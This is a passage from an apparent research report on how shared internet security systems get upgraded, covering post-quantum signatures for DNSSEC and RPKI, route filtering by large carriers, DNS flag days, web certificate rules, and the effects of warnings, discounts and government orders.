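The spread of ECDSA among signed domains shows how long an optional change of algorithm can take. The IETF standardized ECDSA for DNSSEC in 2012. Whisper's *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025) examined 9.9 million signed domains under generic endings such as .com and found that 40.3% used ECDSA in December 2025, up from 32.3% a year earlier. About 58% still used the most common form of RSA. Whisper did not separate RSA keys by length, so its figures don't show how many domains still use short ones.

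A few companies' defaults matter most, as they do for signing itself. Google's network hosted about 41% of the signed domains in the count, and Cloudflare's hosted nearly a quarter.

RPKI is more rigid because its standard permits only one signature algorithm, so validators would reject ROAs that a network signed with another. In 2013 the IETF laid out a procedure for changing the algorithm. Certificate authorities, starting from the top of the system, first issue a second complete set of data under the new algorithm. Everyone who runs a validator must then support the new algorithm by an agreed date. After a further overlap, the authorities withdraw the old set. Nobody has yet used this procedure to change the algorithm.

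### Larger signatures

Post-quantum signatures are hard to adopt partly because they are large. The table gives sizes in bytes for two current algorithms and three post-quantum ones. It also gives the total size of the keys and signatures, excluding all other data, in two common DNSSEC answers: a list of a domain's two keys with one signature, and a reply that a name does not exist, which can need four signatures.

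| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | List of two keys | "No such name" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | 192 | 256 |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 260 | 256 | 776 | 1,024 |
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 2,460 | 2,664 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 5,044 | 9,680 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 7,920 | 31,424 |

DNS servers normally send each answer in one packet. Since 2020, makers of DNS software have recommended a limit of 1,232 bytes, which nearly all networks can carry without splitting the packet. A single ML-DSA-44 signature is almost twice that size. When an answer is too large, the server sends a shortened reply, and the resolver has to repeat the query over TCP, which sets up a connection first. The retry adds delay and uses more of the server's memory, and some firewalls block DNS over TCP.

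An ordinary DNS answer would have room for one Falcon signature but not two. Falcon was also not yet a NIST standard at the end of November 2026. HAWK's signatures were smaller, at 555 bytes for the version with ordinary security, so its withdrawal took away one of the better prospects for DNS. Doubling the size of its keys to restore their strength would have removed much of that advantage.

Engineers at Verisign have proposed another approach, in which a domain signs a large batch of records together. Each answer then carries a fairly short proof that its record belongs to the batch, and resolvers fetch the large signature only occasionally. This would need new resolver software and standards. As of March 2026, DNSSEC still had no post-quantum specification.

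RPKI has no comparable packet limit, because validators download its data in bulk. But every ROA contains two signatures and a public key. These take up about 770 bytes with 2,048-bit RSA, and with ML-DSA-44 they would take up 6,152, eight times as much. For every 100,000 ROAs, each validator would have to download and store roughly 540 megabytes more. While both algorithms were in use, it would need both sets. The simplified design by Schulmann and Vogel, which drops one of the two signatures, would save far more data with ML-DSA-44 than with RSA.

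Size is probably a smaller obstacle for RPKI than for DNS, because a validator can take minutes to download its data, whereas a user is waiting for each DNS answer. The harder problem for RPKI is getting all its authorities and validators to make the same change together.

Replacing ECDSA with ML-DSA-44 would also increase the data sent to set up a web connection. A typical connection uses five signatures and two public keys, counting those in the certificates and in the public records that confirm them. Their total size would grow from 448 bytes to 14,724. In October 2025, Google and Cloudflare announced a test of certificates that, like Verisign's proposal for DNS, replace most of the signatures with a short proof of membership in a signed batch.

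### Why key exchange moved first

At the start of a secure connection, the browser and server use a key exchange to agree on a secret key for encrypting the traffic. By April 2026, post-quantum key exchange protected more than half of the human traffic that Cloudflare handled, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026). Chrome had turned it on by default only two years earlier.

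That share may overstate progress across the whole web. Cloudflare counts only non-automated traffic on its own network, where it could enable server-side support for millions of websites at once. A handful of companies also make nearly all browsers. Smaller hosts and older devices may be well behind.

Key exchange is easier to replace. The browser and server choose a method for each connection, so the browser can offer the new one and fall back if the server does not support it. Certificate authorities don't have to reissue anything. ML-KEM adds only about 2,300 bytes in total, and browsers usually combine it with an older method, so an attacker has to break both.

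Upgrading key exchange has a more immediate benefit than upgrading signatures. Someone who records encrypted traffic today can keep it until they can decrypt it, and no later upgrade will protect that copy. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while people still accept the algorithm. As long as the main threat was a future quantum computer, it made sense to protect key exchange first and leave signatures for later.

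An attack that needs less computation and runs on ordinary computers would weaken that reasoning. Hurst notes that an attacker who could forge signatures could impersonate a server or sign a software update without waiting for a quantum computer. Cloudflare had already begun to worry more about authentication in April because it expected quantum computers to arrive sooner.

The move to post-quantum signatures has barely begun. At the start of 2026, the industry's rules allowed only RSA and elliptic-curve keys in public web certificates, so ordinary websites could not get post-quantum certificates. Cloudflare planned to expand its support for post-quantum authentication during 2026 and deploy it more widely through 2028. It considers authentication harder to upgrade than key exchange because authentication depends on long-lived keys, certificates and other companies' systems.

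### The retirement of SHA-1

The closest precedent with a known timetable is the replacement of SHA-1, a hash function. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and a signature algorithm signs the fingerprint. If someone can create two documents with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Three Chinese researchers announce an attack about 2,000 times cheaper than expected |
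| End of 2013 | NIST ends the use of SHA-1 for new federal signatures |
| January 2016 | Certificate authorities have to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates |
| January 2017 | Chrome begins to reject them |
| February 2017 | Google and the Dutch research institute CWI publish two files with the same fingerprint |
| November 2025 | The IETF forbids new SHA-1 signatures in DNSSEC |
| End of 2030 | NIST's date for ending the remaining federal uses |

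A major browser began refusing SHA-1 certificates almost 12 years after the first serious warning about SHA-1, and only a month before researchers demonstrated a practical attack. NIST had wanted federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, but extended the deadline by three years.

The IETF took more than 20 years to forbid new SHA-1 signatures in DNSSEC, and even then it told resolver developers to keep accepting existing ones because some domains still used them. By December 2025, SHA-1 and the other algorithms missing from Whisper's breakdown together accounted for only about 0.3% of signed generic domains, so DNS operators had almost finished replacing SHA-1 without enforcement.

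Replacing SHA-1 was easier than replacing RSA or ECDSA will be. Its successor already existed when the warning came, and signatures stayed the same size because signers could keep the same type of key. But web certificates could last more than three years when SHA-1's retirement began, while new ones have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and many websites renew them automatically. Once browsers and certificate authorities support a new algorithm, websites could therefore receive new certificates within months.

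### Official and company deadlines

The main deadlines for post-quantum cryptography range from 2027 to 2035, but they cover different things.

| Organization | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own encryption | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | Its whole platform, including authentication | 2029 |
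| White House | Key exchange in the most important federal systems | End of 2030 |
| NCSC | The most important work by high-priority organizations | 1 January 2031 |
| White House | Signatures in the most important federal systems | End of 2031 |
| NIST | RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms no longer allowed | After 2035 |

NIST's date comes from a draft it published in November 2024, which would also discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030. Soghoian reports that NIST is reviewing whether current algorithms remain adequate and plans to issue a faster timetable, so the draft may soon be out of date.

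News reports disagree about the federal deadline for replacing quantum-vulnerable cryptography under the White House's executive order of June 2026. Otto reports that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that the earlier dates apply to "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems", with an extra year for signatures, so the two accounts can both be partly right.

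NIST published ML-KEM and ML-DSA in August 2024. If the web took as long to drop the old algorithms as it took to drop SHA-1 after the 2005 warning, it would finish in 2036. Meeting the 2035 date would therefore require slightly faster progress than that, and meeting the dates around 2030 would require about twice the speed. That is plausible for key exchange, where the change is already half complete on one large network, but much less certain for signatures.

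Before the December findings, Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years. Each can move quickly inside its own network, where it controls both ends of a connection. They did not say whether their target includes the certificates on their public websites. Changing those certificates would also require changes by certificate authorities and browser makers.

None of these dates covers RPKI or DNSSEC as a whole. A federal agency that must change its signatures by the end of 2031 cannot sign its domain with a post-quantum algorithm until the IETF specifies one for DNSSEC and the zones above its own adopt it.

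## Changes made by a few large operators and suppliers

Much of the delay in repairing shared systems comes from waiting for thousands of operators to act separately. A few organizations can shorten the wait because so many users, domains or routes depend on them. A change by one of them can protect people who do nothing, as when a carrier rejects a false route that its customers would otherwise have accepted. It can also pressure operators to act, as when a browser starts warning visitors about unencrypted websites.

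### Carriers that reject invalid routes

A false BGP announcement spreads far only if other networks accept it and pass it on. If Oak announces Elm's addresses by mistake, the route has to go through Oak's provider before it can reach other continents. Most long routes cross at least one transit-free carrier, a very large network that reaches the whole internet without paying other networks to carry its traffic. If all these carriers reject Oak's route, it may still spread among Oak's neighbours, but it has few other paths to distant networks.

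The carriers also helped to get more ROAs signed. Address holders had little reason to sign while nobody checked ROAs, and because few signed, networks had little to check. Doug Madory of Kentik told an APNIC podcast in 2025 that signing "became real" in 2019 and 2020, when a handful of the largest carriers began to reject invalid routes.

Kentik's *How much does RPKI ROV reduce the propagation of invalid routes?* reports that by 2022, being invalid cut a route's spread by between one half and two thirds. In one of its examples, a network added the number 3 to a route announcement on 4 August 2022. Someone probably meant to repeat the network's own number three times, which engineers sometimes do to make a route less attractive. Number 3 belongs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the route appeared to start there and conflicted with the route's ROA. It lost half of its reach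 as Cogent, GTT, Lumen and Tata stopped accepting it.

The US carrier Zayo joined them in two steps. In 2022 it began rejecting invalid routes from other large carriers, which made little difference because most of those carriers were already filtering out such routes. It extended the policy to its own customers' routes in April 2024. Madory and Snijders found that the average spread of invalid routes fell by 24% between the start of 2022 and 1 April 2024, almost all of it before Zayo's second step. The spread of routes that researchers deliberately keep invalid for testing fell similarly, which makes it less likely that the overall fall came from a change in which routes happened to be invalid.

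After Zayo's change, Madory and Snijders counted only one transit-free carrier that still accepted invalid routes. The Italian carrier Sparkle had only incomplete checks in January 2026. It finished the work and a public list of carriers marked it as safe on 3 February, according to Herdes in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*. A small group of companies had therefore taken about six years to stop accepting invalid routes, even though each could act alone.

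A leak in June 2026 tested route checking. The Indian carrier Rcom, which had to block Telegram inside India, announced some of Telegram's addresses as its own, and the announcement spread abroad. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) reports that only 1.6% of Kentik's BGP sources saw the false route for one of the address blocks. In the YouTube leak of 2008, at least two-thirds of the internet switched to the false route. This comparison overstates the benefit of route checking, because routers prefer routes to smaller blocks. Pakistan Telecom had announced a smaller block than YouTube's, while Rcom at first copied Telegram's block exactly.

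Some Telegram users outside India still lost access. Rcom's only transit provider and two other Indian networks had let the false routes through, and Madory concludes that the damage would have stayed in India if those three had rejected the routes.

Twitter's experience comes closer to a before-and-after test. In February 2021 a provider in Myanmar leaked a similar block, and Twitter's users in the region lost service. Twitter then signed ROAs for its routes. A leak from Russia in 2022 did much less damage, and one from Brazil in 2024 caused no outage abroad. Madory cautions that other kinds of filters may have stopped the Brazilian leak.

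Rejection also hurts networks that have only made a mistake. CableLabs reports that more than 80% of the invalid blocks that two detection systems flagged as hijacks were harmless misconfigurations. A large carrier can't easily tell a hijack from a misconfiguration, so its filter reduces the reach of both.

### China signs its routes

For years China was the largest part of the internet with almost no ROAs. Coverage of its routes rose from 4% in April 2026 to 81% by July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. CNNIC, the national registry, published the ROAs for the country's major internet providers.

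Kentik compared CNNIC's data on two dates, 110 days apart:

| | 1 April 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted announcements | 2,336 | 95,535 |
| Those for China Mobile's backbone | 100 | 20,761 |
| Networks with at least one | 290 | 806 |

Kentik says the change took a matter of weeks. In its traffic data, signed routes appear to have overtaken unsigned ones in their share of traffic to China sometime in May. The busiest routes therefore probably had ROAs within two months, while the full change took up to three and a half. Coverage across the Asia-Pacific region rose from 55% to 77%.

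A single ROA for China Mobile, which grew from 69 permitted announcements to 19,975, accounts for about a fifth of the increase. Expanding one ROA this way is quick, but the result is somewhat fragile. The IETF has advised since 2023 against putting many blocks in one ROA, because the whole ROA becomes invalid if its holder loses the right to any one of them. The remaining blocks would then lose their protection unless another ROA covered them.

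The cause of the change is unknown, and Kentik gives none. Some preparatory work is documented. In October 2025, CNNIC wrote its *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025) with China Mobile, the research institutes of China Telecom and China Unicom, and others. The guide makes address holders responsible for creating ROAs for the routes they announce. It also warns that networks without RPKI may become harder to reach or even end up on the margins of the internet. CNNIC (2026) lists a routing security forum that October, a test of RPKI across several networks, and a December course for more than 240 people.

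The carriers that helped write the guide signed most of their routes within nine months. This looks like a planned rollout, although the guide did not order one and none of these accounts mentions a deadline or a government instruction. The guide's warning suggests one possible motive. Chinese engineers may have wanted to sign their routes before foreign networks began refusing unsigned ones, which networks almost everywhere still accept.

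Kentik's figures don't show whether Chinese carriers reject invalid routes from other networks. Indonesia has gone further. Its national registry and an internet exchange, where many networks connect to each other, together raised ROA coverage above 90% and enforced the rejection of invalid routes, according to *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026), a report from APNIC's routing security group.

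### The DNS flag days

Resolvers have often worked around faulty DNS servers. EDNS, a 1999 extension that DNSSEC depends on, lets a resolver attach extra information to a query. A server that doesn't support EDNS should reply with an error, but some servers, or the firewalls in front of them, discarded the query without replying. Resolvers would wait for a reply, then resend the query without EDNS. This workaround kept the affected domains online, but it slowed lookups, complicated the resolvers' code and gave the servers' owners no reason to repair anything.

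One resolver operator could not easily drop the workaround alone. Suppose a website's DNS server has the fault. If a resolver with 5% of users stops retrying, the other 95% can still reach the site, and the 5% will blame their resolver. If resolvers with 80% of users stop retrying at about the same time, the site's owner gets the complaints and has to fix the server.

The makers of BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS therefore agreed on a flag day, a shared date for withdrawing the workaround. From 1 February 2019, new versions of their software would treat a server that did not respond as dead. Cloudflare, Google, Quad9 and Cisco, which run large public resolvers, supported the change. Owners could test their domains on a website in advance.

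The organizers expected that most owners would notice nothing, but that domains with silent servers would become unreachable through updated resolvers. No widespread outage followed. Early repairs probably explain part of this, since a hosting company that corrected its servers fixed all its customers' domains at once. Slow installation probably also explains part of it, because the date applied to new software, and a resolver running an older version kept the workaround until somebody upgraded it. Any failures would therefore have been spread over months, and few people would have connected them with the flag day.

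The second flag day, on 1 October 2020, concerned large DNS answers. Networks split these into fragments, which some firewalls discard and which make forgery easier. The software makers lowered the default size limit from 4,096 bytes to 1,232, so resolvers would have to repeat more queries over TCP. The main expected problem was servers and firewalls that did not allow DNS over TCP.

Again there was no widespread outage, but few of the resolvers that queried the Dutch .nl servers that October had adopted the new limit, so the first month was weak evidence that the limit was harmless. Stronger evidence came later, when upgrades brought the new default to more resolvers without widespread failures.

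The flag days covered only these two faults. In 2025, name servers for millions of domains still mishandled unfamiliar record types, and no group of resolver makers had set a date to stop tolerating this.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

At the end of 2015, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users opened were encrypted. Website owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Some large companies had begun to do this work for them. In September 2014, Cloudflare gave free certificates to about two million customer websites and turned on encryption for them. Cloudflare estimated that this doubled the number of encrypted sites on the web.

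Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server can request and renew them without human help. Hosting companies could therefore build encryption into their standard service, and many website owners got it without asking. Let's Encrypt served 46 million websites with 11 full-time staff in June 2017, and 192 million with 13 by February 2020.

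Browser makers also put pressure on website owners to encrypt their pages. From January 2017, Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Google had announced the plan in 2016, so website owners had time to prepare.

By Firefox's count, the share of opened pages that were encrypted rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. By then it had roughly doubled in a little over four years, much faster than RPKI or DNSSEC spread. Free certificates, warnings and hosts' defaults overlapped, so it's hard to separate their effects. If certificates had still cost money, the warnings would have been much less fair, and site owners would probably have resisted them more.

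Encrypted connections now carry more than 95% of web traffic, while about 35% of users have resolvers that check DNSSEC, according to Qrator Labs' *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026). The first figure is a share of traffic rather than of users, and the gap in actual use is wider, since only about 1% of lookups are for a signed name and have the signature checked.

Qrator Labs, which sells protection against attacks, attributes the difference partly to the number of independent parties involved. DNSSEC requires four parties to do their parts, whereas a website and a browser can encrypt a connection once the website has a certificate. Users can also see a browser warning, but nothing on the screen shows that a DNS answer was signed.

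Encryption protects the connection to a website but does not show that the site's owner is honest. An impostor who registers a name similar to a bank's can get a free certificate for that name as easily as the bank can get one for its own.

### Stricter checks before a certificate

When Elm asks for a certificate, the authority may tell it to place a particular file on its website and then try to fetch that file. If the authority checks from only one location, an attacker who diverts traffic near that location can answer instead of Elm. In February 2020, Let's Encrypt began repeating the check from several distant locations, so an attacker would need to divert traffic from most of them at once.

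Four years later, the CA/Browser Forum made this compulsory. The Forum is a group of certificate authorities and browser makers that writes rules for public web certificates. Its members approved the rule in August 2024 and introduced it in stages.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | Repeat the check from at least two remote locations |
| 15 September 2025 | Refuse the certificate if too many locations disagree |
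| 15 March 2026 | Use at least three remote locations, with agreement from two or more of the world's five address registry regions |
| 15 June 2026 | Use at least four |
| 15 December 2026 | Use at least five |

With two to five remote locations, all but one must agree with the main check. If a false route captures 30% of the internet, and each location has an independent 30% chance of being in the affected part, an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling a single check but only about a 2.5% chance of fooling both the main check and at least three of four remote locations. If the false route captures 90% of the internet, the attacker succeeds about 85% of the time with the same four locations. The rule therefore works best against false routes that don't spread far, so it becomes more useful as more carriers reject invalid routes.

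The August 2026 hijack of Hetzner's addresses passed origin checks. The attacker got a certificate from Let's Encrypt, even though Let's Encrypt checked control of the domain from several locations.

Since 15 March 2026, the Forum's other new rule has required certificate authorities to check DNSSEC when they look up a signed domain from their main location, and to refuse a certificate if the signatures fail. DNSSEC checks from remote locations remain optional. The rule does not protect the roughly 93% of domains without a secure delegation, and it could not have stopped the Hetzner attack, because the attacker diverted traffic meant for the correct address.

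DNSSEC can still help against such attacks indirectly. A domain owner can publish a DNS record that names the only authority allowed to issue the domain's certificates and, with some authorities, the only customer account allowed to request them. An attacker with a different account then couldn't get a certificate, even after diverting the website's traffic. If the domain is signed with DNSSEC, the attacker can't remove this restriction by forging a DNS answer.

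The rule also exposes signing mistakes. The 2025 scan by Misell and colleagues found 640,000 domains whose signatures failed. Their owners may not have noticed, since most visitors' resolvers don't check signatures, but an authority that follows the rule will refuse to renew their certificates. New certificates now last at most 200 days, so owners who use certificates should find out within about seven months.

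These rules have force because browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks them. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after a series of compliance failures. Authorities had to start refusing certificate requests that failed checks from several locations 13 months after the Forum voted for the rule, and more than five years after Let's Encrypt introduced its first version of the checks.

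### What the successful changes have in common

| Change | Visible date | New default | Who could enforce it | Trial or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers reject invalid routes | No shared date | Each carrier's filters | The largest carriers | Reports of the traffic that a filter would block |
| China signs its routes | None known | Signing through CNNIC | CNNIC and the big carriers | Unknown |
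| DNS flag days | 1 February 2019 and 1 October 2020 | New resolver versions | Software makers and public resolvers | A public test website |
| Web encryption | Chrome's dates in 2017 and 2018 | Hosts' automatic certificates | Browser makers | A practice service at Let's Encrypt |
| Stricter certificate checks | A published timetable | Authorities' own procedures | Browser makers | Six months of checks before refusal became compulsory |

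In every case, a small group could change the outcome for everyone else. A visible date was less essential, since the carriers acted without one, but the lack of one may help explain why they took six years.

Tests can remove a reason for delay, because operators often fear breaking something more than they fear an attack. Kentik labels its customers' traffic by RPKI status, originally to show them how much traffic they would lose by rejecting invalid routes. Madory told APNIC's podcast that they would typically lose very little.

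These cases all worked at least partly, and failed efforts may have had the same features. For comparison, at World IPv6 Launch on 6 June 2012, large websites and internet providers permanently turned on IPv6, the newer addressing system, after a one-day trial the year before. The change had a date, new defaults and a test, but nobody withdrew the older IPv4. Fourteen years later, only about half of Google's users reach it over IPv6. Setting a date seems to help most when something stops working after that date.

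Tests can also mislead. Contradictory reports from resolvers delayed the first root key change by a year, but the change then caused little trouble.

### The dangers of concentration

An operator that can protect many people at once can also harm them. During an outage on 20 February 2026, Cloudflare withdrew the routes of some customers who use their own IP addresses on its network (Cloudflare, 2026). According to a summary alongside Cloudflare's *BGP Role model*, the company has enough capacity to route more than 20% of the web, and an automated configuration error leaked routes from its Miami data centre.

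Shared software creates a similar risk. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), using figures from the maker of a program called Routinator, reports that 72% of the installations that check RPKI data run that program. The next most common program runs at 21%. A flaw in Routinator could therefore disable origin checks in most of the networks that perform them, or make those networks reject legitimate routes. Chung found that only 14% of networks that checked routes themselves used validators in more than one network.

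Widespread enforcement also makes small mistakes more damaging. Kentik reports that when North Korea signed its four IPv4 blocks, a misconfiguration cut the whole country off from the internet. In January 2024, faulty signing software for Russia's .ru domain made hundreds of major websites unreachable for about four hours, according to Qrator Labs. An error like this affects more people as more users rely on resolvers that check signatures.

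The other complaint is about who makes the rules. Website owners have no vote in the CA/Browser Forum, and its votes do not bind the browser makers. In September 2019 the Forum rejected a proposal to shorten certificates' maximum life to about 13 months, mainly because certificate authorities opposed it. Apple, which had supported the proposal, then announced that its Safari browser would refuse longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020. The whole industry had to comply with one company's decision, though the shorter limit was probably good for security.

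Supporters of central action can reply that browsers and carriers were just as large before they began to enforce these protections, and that their inaction affected everyone too. Large operators can also help undo mistakes. In 2021 a fault in Amazon's DNS service broke Slack's domain just after Slack turned on DNSSEC, and resolvers could keep the faulty delegation for 24 hours. Slack could speed up its recovery only by asking Google, Cloudflare and internet providers to clear their caches. Without large resolvers, it would have had to ask thousands of operators, though the error would have done no harm if resolvers did not check DNSSEC.

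The concern about common points of failure applies mainly to shared services and software, more than to shared policies. The DNS flag days gave several independent programs the same policy, so a bug in one would not have stopped the others. Certificate authorities that check from several locations likewise depend less on any single network. Where operators do share software or a service, they can reduce the risk by running a second validator or using a second provider.

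Diversity does not resolve the complaint that private companies set the rules. The staged certificate checks had public timetables and trial periods, which give outsiders a chance to find problems before a rule takes effect. But someone with a good objection still has to persuade a browser maker to consider it.

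## Warnings, payments and government orders

Many operators run their own equipment, and no browser maker, carrier or other large company can upgrade it or cut them off. Researchers, registries and governments have used warnings, discounts, pledges and legal orders to try to persuade or compel these operators to secure their equipment.

### The campaign on misused time servers

Time servers tell other computers the correct time. In late 2013, attackers began using a diagnostic feature in many of these servers to flood victims with unwanted traffic. Operators could turn the feature off without affecting the time service, but most did not know about the problem.

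*Exit from Hell?*, by Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, describes a campaign to warn them. From 22 November 2013, the researchers scanned the IPv4 internet every week for servers that answered the diagnostic request. They spread each scan over 48 hours to limit the load on any network and left out networks whose administrators objected.

They helped CERT/CC, Cisco and MITRE, which managed the CVE catalogue, write public advisories. They also gave lists of exposed addresses to contacts at hundreds of large internet providers and response teams, and to clearing houses such as Shadowserver, which alerted their subscribers.

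The number of exposed servers fell 92.4% in about ten weeks, from a peak of 1,651,199 on 15 December 2013 to 126,080 by 24 February 2014. The scans covered 13 weeks in total.

In *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla*, Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues analysed a separate set of weekly scans and found nearly the same pattern. They counted 1.4 million servers on 10 January, 677,000 two weeks later, 366,000 on 7 February and 177,000 on 21 February. The number roughly halved every two weeks, whereas it took 88 days for half of the outdated LND nodes on the Lightning Network to upgrade. The decline then stalled at around 110,000 from mid-March, and Kührer and colleagues still found 87,463 in June.

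### How much the warnings contributed

The timing of the drops fits the warnings. The count barely moved in late December, even after a security company had written about the attacks. It fell by 15.4% right after the researchers released a CVE and a partial list of addresses, and by 43.4% in the week they sent the complete list twice and two more advisories appeared.

But the attacks grew in the same weeks, as time-server traffic rose from about 0.001% of internet traffic in November to about 1% in mid-February, more than all DNS traffic. Czyz and colleagues point out that this traffic cost money for both the victims and the providers that hosted the misused servers, which may partly explain the fast repair. An operator who ignored the warning could therefore expect a larger bill. Operators rarely have that incentive to add missing protections such as route filters.

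About 5.7 million time servers that had only a milder form of the fault provide a rough comparison. The same advisories covered them, but the researchers left them off the lists they sent out. Kührer and colleagues report that the number of servers with the milder fault fell by 33.9%, but that figure includes servers on the lists. Without those, the fall was about 18%, assuming that operators who fixed the serious fault also fixed the milder one, as the advisories recommended.

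Direct warnings don't account for all of the gap between 92% and 18%. Attackers preferred the servers with the serious fault, so operators of those servers had more reason to act even without a warning.

Differences between countries also suggest that the researchers' contacts helped. In the United States, where the researchers had many contacts, only 2.6% of the servers that had been exposed still were, compared with 35% in France and 48% in Taiwan. But American providers may also have had more staff or suffered more from the attacks, so the cause is uncertain.

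Internet providers probably secured many of their customers' time servers for them. In each of 73 networks, more than 100 exposed servers disappeared within a week and none came back. Kührer and colleagues think these providers blocked the traffic centrally, because so many separate administrators were unlikely to have acted at once. One email to a provider could therefore protect hundreds of servers.

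The warnings probably sped up the repair considerably, but nobody can say by how much. Kührer and colleagues say they cannot prove what caused the fall or which channel worked best, but their conversations with providers suggested that repeated personal contact helped more than public advisories "that nobody reads".

### Warnings through national response teams

A later campaign had a better comparison group and a much less encouraging result. In *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues looked for DNS servers that let anyone on the internet change a domain's records, a configuration mistake that an operator can fix alone. In early 2017 they found 381,965 affected domains on 5,575 servers.

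Privacy rules had made it hard to find the owners' email addresses, so the researchers wrote to computer security incident response teams, which handle security problems for a country or sector. In September and October 2017 they sent up to three rounds of emails to 44 teams and compared the results with those of 36 teams they had not yet contacted.

| | Teams that received warnings | Teams that did not |
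|---|---|---|
| Servers repaired | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Domains repaired | 14.2% | 22.3% |

The average repair rate per notified team was 26.2%. This is higher than 20.4% because it gives each team equal weight, however many affected servers the team had. Operators who were sent no emails repaired almost as many servers, so neither figure measures the effect of the emails. On these totals, the warnings added about one percentage point to the repair rate for servers and nothing to the rate for domains.

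The emails may have brought some repairs forward. Nosyk and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in timing, with more repairs soon after the warnings. However, the researchers did not assign teams to the two groups at random. The notified teams all belonged to one professional community, and the operators in their countries may have differed in other ways.

In early 2018 the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and included a link to a website where each could compare its progress with others'. By the end of all the rounds, operators had repaired 98% of the domains and 54% of the servers. The 98% mostly reflects repairs at a single Japanese network, which hosted 95% of the affected domains. The researchers had contacted Japan's response team in May 2017, before anyone else, and only about 43,000 affected domains remained worldwide after that. Almost nine-tenths of the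 domain repairs followed the contact with Japan, before the researchers emailed roughly 200 other teams, and most of the rest followed those emails.

The warnings probably had less effect than in the time-server campaign because operators had felt no harm. The researchers found no evidence that attackers were using the weakness, and a decoy server they later ran for seven months attracted no attempts to exploit it. The warnings also depended on intermediaries who could rarely compel anyone to act, and about 2% of the national teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate.

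The repairs lasted, however. A scan in 2022 found only 5,495 affected domains, although about a fifth of them had been exposed since 2017.

### Discounts for signed domains

A warning can prompt an operator to change one setting, but DNSSEC requires someone to replace keys and renew signatures for years. The registries for the Netherlands (.nl) and Sweden (.se) therefore began giving registrars a small discount for each signed domain in the early 2010s. The Dutch discount was less than one euro a year.

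A discount of 50 cents a year per domain is too little to interest someone with one domain. But a registrar with 100,000 domains would save €50,000 a year, which could cover the cost of making automatic signing the default.

Chung and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017) that about half of .nl and .se domains had DNSSEC keys by the end of 2016, compared with around 1% of .com domains. The gap probably isn't a coincidence, but both registries had also promoted DNSSEC and helped registrars use it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it the discount caused. OVH and the former Google Domains later reached about 45% by signing by default, which suggests signing by default matters more than what leads a company to adopt it.

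Paying for each signed domain rewards quantity. Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found in *Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment* (2018) that operators who signed in bulk often fell short of recommended practice, for example in how they replaced their keys. A domain with an old key is still much better protected than an unsigned one, so paying discounts only for domains that pass regular checks is a better response than ending them. A registry can automate these checks.

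A discount is also limited to domains under the registry that offers it. The registry for .com could have a far larger effect than any country's registry, but it would have to give up far more revenue.

### The MANRS pledge

Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) is a voluntary programme that began in 2014. Internet providers that join promise to filter false route announcements, publish which addresses they announce and keep their contact details current. The programme also encourages them to block traffic with forged source addresses.

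*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022), the first independent study of the programme, used public routing data to check whether members kept their promises. More than 95% of member networks met the requirement to register their routes, and more than 83% met the filtering requirement. Members were more likely than other networks to follow these practices.

This shows that membership is a fairly good sign of a careful network, but not that joining makes a network more careful. A provider that already filters its customers' announcements can join with almost no changes, while one that does not would first have to change its equipment and procedures. The difference between members and non-members could therefore have existed before the programme did. Comparing the same networks before and after they joined would be a better test.

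Even if the pledge changes behaviour, it applies only to networks that volunteer, and the networks that cause the most trouble have the least reason to do so. A large company or government agency could extend the pledge's reach by making membership a condition of its contracts, which would give providers a commercial reason to join and stay in good standing.

### Orders on DNSSEC and routing

Governments can order operators to act instead of relying on volunteers. In August 2008, weeks after the release of Kaminsky's DNS fix, the White House budget office told federal agencies to sign their .gov domains by December 2009. In January 2010, *Network World* reported that about 80% of government websites had missed the deadline.

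Agencies fell short of the order's standard but still moved unusually fast. About 20% of the sites had signed with DNSSEC within 16 months, before the DNS root itself was signed. Eight years later, at most 1% of all domains had DNSSEC.

For routing, a January 2025 executive order required US civilian agencies to publish ROAs for the addresses they hold. Because ROAs are public, outsiders can check compliance without relying on the agencies' reports.

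Private networks have faced less pressure. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed in *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) that broadband providers write confidential plans for securing BGP, including their use of RPKI. The FCC also wanted quarterly progress reports from the largest providers. These duties would have been weaker than a requirement to reject invalid routes by a fixed date.

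Its main legal basis was the FCC's own ruling that broadband is a "telecommunications service", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). A federal appeals court rejected that classification in January 2025.

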